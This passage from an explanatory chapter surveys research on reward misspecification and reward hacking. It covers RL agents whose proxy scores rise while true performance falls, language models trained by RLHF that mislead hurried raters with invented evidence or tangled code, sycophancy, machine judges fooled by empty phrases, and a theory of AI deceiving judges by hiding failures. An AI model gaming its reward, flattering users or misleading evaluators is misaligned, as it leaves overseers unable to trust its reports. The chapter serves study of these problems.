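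That abrupt stop suggests that administrators timed the help around the measure. Yet childcare may be what a parent needs to keep a new job, and a person who stays for three months may well stay longer. The survey relied on the administrators' memories and didn't follow the trainees, so it can't show whether the benefits lasted.

*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book about the programme and its successor, sorts such responses into three groups. Some are accounting tricks with no effect on the organisation. Some raise the measured result and do harm. Others do some good, but less than the same effort would do elsewhere. The childcare probably belongs in the last group. The choice of reporting day looks like an accounting trick, but Courty and Marschke's evidence on earnings places it in the harmful group.

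Centres could also improve their figures by choosing whom to train, a practice known as cream skimming. For example, an applicant whose chance of finding a job would rise from 80 to 85 percent with training is more likely to count as a success than one whose chance would rise from 20 to 50 percent, even though the second would gain six times as much. The Department adjusted each centre's target for its local labour market and the kinds of people it served, which reduced the incentive to do this but did not remove it.

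Motives are also hard to establish here. A programme may be full of employable people because managers chose them, but people also decide for themselves whether to apply, and some never hear of the programme. Heckman and colleagues found that cream skimming was an important feature of the programme, alongside eligibility rules, applicants' own choices and lack of information. An observer who compared only the trainees with everyone eligible would wrongly attribute the whole difference between the two groups to the managers.

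### When a measured target helps

Before 1982, the federal government had tried to control training centres through detailed rules. Targets let local staff use what they knew about trainees and employers, and Courty and Marschke note that many analysts consider the system a success. The 90-day limit probably made the employment rate a better guide than before, even though centres learned to work around it. Courty and Marschke describe the system's history as trial and error, in which designers see how people respond to a measure and then revise it. The NBA did much the same when it removed long misses from players' percentages and kept the statistic.

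Many studies in laboratories and firms have found that pay for performance improves performance, but others have found no effect, and some have found that it makes performance worse. A measured target is most likely to help when the easiest way to raise the number is to do the work, as the multitask model would predict.

Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied providers that helped people find jobs. The providers' contracts moved from partly to wholly performance-based pay, but not all at once, so Koning and Heinrich could compare the change in results under the new terms with the change over the same period under the old ones. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the contracts from that of the economy.

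The providers gamed the system, including by selecting clients, but Koning and Heinrich found that this had little effect on results. Among people who were easier to employ, payment entirely by results appears to have increased the number who found jobs, but it did not make the jobs last longer. If the additional jobs lasted as long as the others, these clients spent more time in work overall, which is a real benefit.

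## Experiments in which the true goal is also measured

The true goal of the job-training programme was slow and expensive to measure, but in a simulation, experimenters can easily measure the true goal in every run. They write two reward functions, a proxy and a *true reward* that represents the intended goal. They train a learning program on the proxy alone and record the true reward as it trains. They then change one factor, such as the size of the program or the length of its training, and repeat the experiment.

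In the footballer's case, the club would pay for passes all season while an analyst counted goals without showing the player the count. The club would then repeat the season with a faster but otherwise identical player. A story like the boat's shows that gaming can happen, and repeated runs also show how far performance on the true goal falls, when it falls and which factors make it worse.

### Larger networks and sudden drops

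Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic studies of this kind. They wrote nine faulty proxies for the Atari game Riverraid and for simulators of road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and a diabetic patient's blood glucose. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Another four replaced the intended quantity with a different one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. The ninth used only the speeds near a merge.

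Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes on each proxy. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the smallest, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the proxy reward generally rose, but the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. These five included one of the four wrongly weighted proxies and three of the four substitutions. This suggests that measuring the wrong thing is riskier than weighting the right things badly, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

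In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size because the program switched to a different strategy. In one case, the automated cars began blocking slip roads. Smaller networks let a waiting car merge, which slows the other cars slightly, but larger networks kept it on the slip road.

Keeping a car from merging can raise the average speed, which is the proxy. Suppose 20 cars slow to 24 metres per second to let one more in, so that all 21 average 24. If the extra car never joins, the others travel at 26 and the average is 24.8, even counting the stationary car, whose driver never gets to work. Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating from smaller neural networks would not catch every shift like this.

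In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. When the traffic program could control its acceleration more finely, it received about the same proxy reward but less true reward. More COVID testing gave the program better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

More capable programs did not always do worse. With another Riverraid proxy, which rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores rose too. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.)

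Checking whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not have prevented most of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation in each program's own behaviour early in training and again when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower the second time but still clearly positive, even in tasks where the true reward had fallen.

They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small network that they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. One detector scored 89 percent on a traffic task but only 45 percent on the COVID task. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

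### Optimising against a model of the judge

Language models are usually trained on a proxy built from human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To measure the true goal as well, researchers would have to keep asking people for new judgments, which is expensive.

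In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

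They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, they changed the model a little at a time so that its answers would earn higher proxy scores.

To measure how far each method moved the answers from those of the original model, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection, it is

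KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Write d for the square root of KL, and R for the average gold score, with the original model's average set to zero and one standard deviation of gold scores as the unit. These formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial improvement and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For illustration only, the curves can be drawn with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n selection, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

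With n = 10, KL is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so d is 1.18 and R is 1.18 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.18), or 0.83. With n = 10,000, d is 2.87 and R is 0.81. Choosing from 10,000 answers therefore gives a slightly worse result than choosing from ten. The same calculation for reinforcement learning gives the last column:

| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the peak | d = 1.18, R = 0.83 | d = 4, R = 1.29 |
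| At the peak | d = 2 (n ≈ 147), R = 1.00 | d ≈ 7.4, R ≈ 1.48 |
| After the peak | d = 2.87, R = 0.81 | d = 15, R = 0.88 |

In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked, so someone who saw only the proxy score would have had no reason to stop optimizing.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They are less confident about the reinforcement learning formula near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep initial improvement.

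When a club chose players by their scores, ordinary luck made the top scorer disappointing but never made a higher score a bad sign. Gao and colleagues likewise argued that ordinary noise in a reward model would have slowed the rise in gold score but not reversed it. They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

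Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Two sizes are not much evidence, and size may also have mattered less here because both language models could already write fluent answers before the optimisation began, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger networks discovered new strategies, such as parking the car.

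### What later experiments changed

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could deliver rose roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

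The gain grows very slowly. If it were proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. The rule fitted well in every setting, although log M without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies.

Aouad and colleagues also explain why more optimisation eventually stops helping. In their simplified model, comparisons provide no information about answers that were not compared, so the data can support only a limited improvement. Once the policy has moved far enough to use that information, moving further brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They recommend that the permitted KL grow with log M, so ten times as much data would justify adding about 2.3 to it. They tested the rule by selecting and reweighting existing answers, but have not tested it by training a policy or with human preferences.

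The gold score does not always fall after peaking. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families and found that the gold score levelled off while the proxy score kept rising. Between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

One experiment compared two proxies of equal accuracy, neither of which checked facts. The first favoured confident, specific answers, and in 97 to 100 percent of test questions, models trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. The second favoured the appearance of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67 to 98 percent of factual questions. A proxy's overall accuracy therefore does not predict what a model will learn from it.

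In other experiments, performance on the true goal falls almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning, where the true goal was accurate answers. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 separate cases fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, on a set of 320 cases, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

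*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) offers a possible explanation for these different patterns, using a model small enough to calculate exactly. One proxy overrated poor outputs that were rare at first. Optimising it raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as those outputs came to dominate. The other proxy's largest error was on an output that was already common, and the true reward fell from the start. A designer who expects the usual rise and fall might stop too late, because in the second case any optimisation lowers the true reward.

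Training a new proxy on recent answers should help, because it corrects the errors that the language model has come to exploit. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total movement into k rounds with a new proxy each time would raise the final gold score by βd log k. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested repeated updates to a proxy that predicted an expert model's scores. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the language model over-optimised it within another 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was harder to over-optimise.

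### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

A designer can also subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when a policy moves away from a reference policy that behaves acceptably. Language model developers commonly base this penalty on the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues compared such penalties with the kind their theorem supports, which is based on the situations a policy reaches.

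They used three of Pan and colleagues' simulators, a language model that answers single prompts, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant appears watered. The table gives the true reward, with higher numbers better, for the best version of each kind of penalty:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations | Trained on true reward |
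|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty | Not tried |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference. Penalising actions prevented most of the damage, but in the glucose and pandemic tasks it brought essentially no improvement over the reference policy. Penalising situations achieved about 86 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought in the glucose task, but only about 21 percent in the pandemic task. For the language model, the two penalties are identical because each episode is a single answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long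 conversations or use tools.

The form of the penalty also matters. If a policy makes an output 10,000 times as likely as under the reference, rather than 1,000 times, the main term of the KL penalty for that output rises by only a third, while that of the χ<sup>2</sup> penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues favour, rises tenfold. The χ<sup>2</sup> penalty therefore discourages bizarre outputs more strongly, and for the language model it gave a slightly higher true reward than KL (16.94 against 16.81).

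Penalising situations requires a second network that learns to distinguish the new policy's situations from the reference policy's, whereas a program can calculate the penalty on actions directly. One version of the situation penalty had a reasonable median score in the traffic task, but its five runs differed so widely that at least one must have failed badly. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A designer without access to that reward would have to guess how strong to make the penalty.

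Comparing penalised runs with unpenalised ones may also make penalties look better than they are. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL, so it worked much like stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Even so, a fair test would compare the penalised run with an unpenalised run that stopped near its peak, not one that continued long after it.

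Staying close to the reference policy doesn't help much if the proxy overvalues something the policy already does often. In the exact calculation from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, tightly restricted optimisation kept the true reward at 0.60 when the errors were on rare outputs, but the same kind of restriction let it fall to 0.04 when the largest error was on a common output.

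### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrected the proxy instead of restraining the policy. Each round of their method compares complete runs by the new policy with complete runs by the reference policy, then adds a learned correction to the proxy and trains the policy again.

The method favours lowering rewards over raising them because designers more often overlook a loophole than undervalue good behaviour. It is also designed to leave the rewards unchanged when the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Without these two features, training was less stable and true reward was lower.

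They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. It beat the reference policy on true reward in all four and matched or beat every alternative they tried, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. After only two corrections, it was well ahead of the alternatives in every task except traffic. It generally remained competitive even when the reference policy acted at random.

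The main drawback is the effort the comparisons require. A run in the glucose task has 5,760 steps, or 20 days at one step every five minutes, and a person would have to compare two such records. In the experiments, a computer instead generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random noise, so the training still used information about the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues averaged their results over only three runs per setting. Further training on the repaired glucose reward eventually made the policy worse, so at least one repaired reward still had weaknesses.

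Wang and colleagues tested audits in which a model risks a fine. Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones when the average fine was the same. For example, an offender fined 10 on one answer in ten loses an average of 1 per answer, the same as one fined 2 on every second answer. Random audits worked as well as targeted ones, which helps an overseer who doesn't know where to look.

### The true reward is also a choice

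In all these experiments, the "true" goal is whatever the experimenters chose to measure. That choice matters in the glucose task, where Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits, as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, which Pan and colleagues counted as a failure.

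Pan et al. made cost the true reward and health the proxy, while Laidlaw et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. did the reverse. A treatment plan that spent heavily to protect the patient would fail in the first study and succeed in the other two. Pan et al. had in mind a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, so their choice is defensible, but the simulator can't be used to determine which goal is right.

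A gold reward model is also a questionable judge. Gao and colleagues show which answers their system chose when asked what is full of holes but still holds water, a riddle most people would answer with "a sponge". Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the score for the sponge.

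Laidlaw and colleagues did not train their language model on its "true" reward, which was itself a reward model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

Such experiments may therefore underestimate how far a policy strays from what people want. If the gold and proxy models both overvalue long answers, a policy that writes needlessly long ones raises both scores and appears to improve. Gao and colleagues warned that reward models tend to resemble one another, and that people may prefer answers that only appear to match what they want. Their curves measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, which excludes any further gap between the gold model and people's intentions.

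## When the score is a judge's impression

Gao and colleagues used a program in place of human judges. When people do the judging, they get tired, hurry and see only part of what happened. Training rewards whatever wins their approval, which can be better work or work that only looks better.

### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train a program on human verdicts without asking a person to watch everything it does. This approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. They could also call the two equal, and the researchers dropped any pair that people said they couldn't compare.

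A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It gives a number to each moment of a clip and adds them up. If the totals for two clips are R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>2</sub></sup>)

If the totals are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. If they actually choose it 95 percent of the time, training pushes the totals apart until they differ by about 3. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, people compare some of them, and the reward model is adjusted again.

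People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the programs did, and a comparison usually took them three to five seconds. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, adds that its staff spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a less elegant backflip.

The formula contains the judge's choice but not the true outcome, so the reward can't reflect anything that doesn't affect the choice. Christiano and colleagues had this problem with the simulated robots. The standard versions of these tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but a person watching a video can't see torque. The researchers removed the penalty because no amount of human feedback would have taught it.

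Some failures come from the reward model rather than the judge. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, and collected all its feedback at the start of training. A policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. Anyone watching could have seen the problem, but no more comparisons were being collected. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct a policy that exploits this kind of error. Further feedback can't correct the policy if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

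### A hand in front of the camera

The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera is the standard example of a judge making the same mistake each time. A single flat image shows the direction of an object but not its distance, so a hand 10 centimetres wide at half a metre from the camera looks as wide as a 20-centimetre object at one metre. Hovering in the right place can therefore look the same as holding the object, and it is much easier because the fingers don't have to close on anything. Judges who honestly preferred the clip that looked more like a grasp would have trained the robot to hover, and asking more people to judge the same view would have strengthened the error.

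The depth cues OpenAI added were thick white lines in the scene. Its post doesn't give a success rate before or after the change, so the case shows that the trick occurred and that the lines fixed it, but not how well the robot then learned to grasp.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of case into a theory. In their model the policy sees the whole situation, while the judge sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by how good she expects them to be. Write J for the average true value of a policy and J<sub>obs</sub> for the average value it appears to have. On some occasions the judge overestimates the result, by E<sup>+</sup> on average over all occasions, and on others she underestimates it, by E<sup>−</sup> on average. Then

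J<sub>obs</sub> = J + E<sup>+</sup> − E<sup>−</sup>

Training on the judge's comparisons raises J<sub>obs</sub>. It can do this by raising J, which is what everyone wants, or in either of two other ways:

- *Deceptive inflation* raises E<sup>+</sup> and the apparent value J<sub>obs</sub>. The policy hides bad outcomes, or otherwise gets credit for good ones that did not happen.
- *Overjustification* lowers E<sup>−</sup> and also lowers the true value J. The policy spends more on displaying its good work than the display is worth.

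Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes but uses the whole hour. The adviser ends up well informed, but they have no time left to plan.

They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The chosen policy has a higher J<sub>obs</sub> than the best policy but a lower J. Its J<sub>obs</sub> − J, which equals E<sup>+</sup> − E<sup>−</sup>, is therefore larger, so its E<sup>+</sup> must be higher or its E<sup>−</sup> lower. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge and that she makes unlimited comparisons.

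Their first example is an assistant that installs software while the judge reads a log of what it did. It has installed a driver, worth 1, and can now try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10, failure subtracts 5, and the two are equally likely. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. If it tries the installation, the average total is (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 with errors shown and (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0 with errors hidden.

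If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely. She then values the silence at (−5 + 1)/2 = −2, although a hidden failure is worth −5. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so training favours it. In this example, she must be more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure before training favours showing the errors.

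Making the judge more suspicious does not always help, as their second example shows. The assistant has installed Python, worth 1, and can then try to install an add-on called NumPy, again with even odds. The total becomes 6 if this succeeds and 0 if it fails. The log records failures but not successes, unless the assistant asks for a long report. The judge dislikes reading this report, and asking for it lowers the total by 1 if the installation succeeds. The table shows each policy's actual value, and its apparent value to a judge who puts the probability of success at 10 or 90 percent when the log records neither outcome.

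| Policy | True value | Suspicious judge (10%) | Trusting judge (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install, no report | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install, long report | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Don't install | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

With these numbers, training produces the long report, which is overjustification, until the judge's trust passes 30 percent. Above that, it produces an assistant that does nothing and takes the credit. No level of trust leads to the best policy, which is to install without a report, because that policy produces the same silent log as doing nothing only half the time and a visible failure the other half.

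The theory simplifies its judges by assuming that their beliefs don't change as the policy learns. Lang and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear if the judge knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, because she would then know how often a silent log meant failure. A judge who occasionally checks what happened when a log is silent would be somewhere between these two cases. Finding out how often real judges are fooled takes an experiment with people.

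### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks in which they could check correctness independently of the raters. In one, a language model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for it. Several people without a time limit had established the correct answers. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

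Wen and colleagues first trained both models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on examples. They then trained the question-answering model separately with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models, so it represented general human preferences.

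Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, raters usually wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This crude reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

In the final evaluation, thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial stage and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions from each task without knowing whether an output came from before or after the training.

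| | Answers, general reward | Answers, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval by raters | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

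The last row covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after results are for the same questions. The raters approved about 30 of every 100 wrong programs before the training and 48 after it. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts on answers were less accurate than random guessing.

The first and third rows imply that, if true correctness had stayed exactly the same, nearly all the additional errors about programs would have been approvals of wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, nearly a third of the additional errors would have been rejections of right answers, so the training seems to have made verdicts on both right and wrong answers less reliable.

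Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, since error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of raters, depending on the setting.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved this time, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This is the study's best evidence that the imperfect reward caused the harm, because the training method was otherwise the same. This training did not reward the explanations of answers, which were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure.

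The trained models misled people in recognisable ways. Before training, the question-answering model often made up irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more persuasive, in one case with made-up statistics, and it defended the same answer throughout. Wrong programs written after training had fewer separately named parts and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests but failed the first test a rater wrote. The program written after training passed only 26.8 percent, yet passed every test the rater thought of.

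The study's design partly explains the programming result, because both the reward and the raters relied on a few simple tests. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, since that reward had nothing to do with the passages or the time limit. But a 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The study shows what this training does to hurried judges of two small models, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill.

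### Answers that agree with the judge

A judge can also be wrong because an answer flatters her. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a mistaken user over a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out a weakness in the study's experiments on people, which used a model explicitly told to deceive, but the existing comparisons don't have this problem.

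The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 within days of releasing it. The updated model praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

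The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the update combined several changes, so the thumbs-up reward may not be the only cause. Even so, the trial could not have revealed the problem, because it measured user approval, which a flattering model raises.

Such a reward is risky because users can prefer a model that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair it, yet they rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more. Training a model on those ratings would reward flattery.

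### Machine judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because people are slow and expensive, but these models can be swayed by things that would not fool a person. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide whether an answer matched a known correct one. They submitted answers that contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Many judges, including large commercial models, accepted a substantial share of these as correct.

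The researchers found the weakness during a training run, when a policy stopped solving problems and produced little besides empty openings. The judge had the correct answer, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain its mistakes. Adding empty openings, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data nearly eliminated the problem for phrases of this kind. It is less clear how well this protects against tricks that aren't in the training data.

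Style is harder to filter out than an empty phrase because good answers have style too. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that trained a model on a reward learned from users' votes on a question-and-answer site. The model wrote longer answers of lower quality. The 2026 experiments described earlier, with legal jargon and with confident invention, followed the same pattern with machine judges.

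### Does the policy deceive?

Researchers disagree about what to call this behaviour. Lang and colleagues, borrowing a definition from other researchers, use "deceptive" for the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require intent, so the robot hand qualifies. Under definitions that do, the hand probably wasn't deceiving anybody. It moved at random at first, people preferred some of the clips, and training made the movements in those clips more common.

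Dharna and colleagues use both kinds of language in the same collection. They write that the NetHack agents which stayed on the early levels did not know this was undesirable and were simply maximising their feedback. A few pages later, they write that optimisation can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees". These descriptions are compatible if "deceptively" refers to the effect on the viewer.

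For language models the question is more open, because a model that can answer a question correctly might represent both the truth and what a rater will believe. The results of Wen and colleagues could arise with or without a plan to persuade. Their models had no contact with the raters during training, and keeping whatever scored well would be enough to produce persuasive arguments. The control experiment shows that the reward made the difference, which both explanations predict.

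Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Probes had scored 99.3 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 50, at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when given a hidden cue. But the probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned from the imperfect reward. This result doesn't show whether the model had no internal representation of its programs being wrong, and so no sign of deceit to find, or whether the probe missed a sign that was there.

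Better evidence would come from changing what the model is told about the rater and observing how it responds. If the model writes persuasively only out of habit, it should behave much as before when told that the rater has read the passage or can run all 34 tests. A model that takes account of the rater should become more careful, then return to its old behaviour when told that the rater is in a hurry. It would also help to test whether the model gives the right answer when nothing depends on a rater's approval. If it does, but argues for the wrong answer in front of a rater, ignorance doesn't explain the wrong answer.

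Whether a policy has learned a fixed habit or models its judge matters for predicting what it will do next, though not to a rater who has just approved a wrong program. A fixed habit can fail as soon as the judge changes, as the hovering hand's did when the white lines appeared, whereas a policy that models its judge might find a way around the new lines.

### Help for the judge

Giving the judge a better view works well when someone knows what the judge is missing. The white lines were an easy fix for the robot hand because the designers had noticed that depth was the problem. In Lang and colleagues' software examples, the equivalent would be a log that always records, in a single line, whether an installation was attempted and how it ended. The assistant could then no longer exploit the missing information, and a long report would be unnecessary.

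More time should help raters, but the evidence is indirect. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters with three minutes were often wrong, while raters with no time limit were reliable enough that their answers served as the standard. Those answers also came from several people instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. Raters spent a few extra seconds on the trained model's programs, but this did not protect them from error.

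How much a tool helps depends on how well the judge uses it. Wen and colleagues let their programmers run any test they liked, and the programs passed, because the training had rewarded passing simple tests. A larger set of tests written without time pressure exposed the errors. Agents that write code to satisfy the tests they are given raise the same problem on a larger scale.

Another model can point out faults that the judge would have missed. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people a language model's written criticisms of summaries, which helped them find about 50 percent more flaws. The test included some summaries that people had written to mislead. This makes it more relevant here than most research on such aids, which, as Wen and colleagues note, leaves out subtle and misleading errors.

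In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise programs. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to human-written ones in 63 percent of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone and found about as many real ones. A critic trained on reviewers' approval is itself rewarded for a judge's impression, so it may be rewarded for reporting an alarming bug that does not exist.

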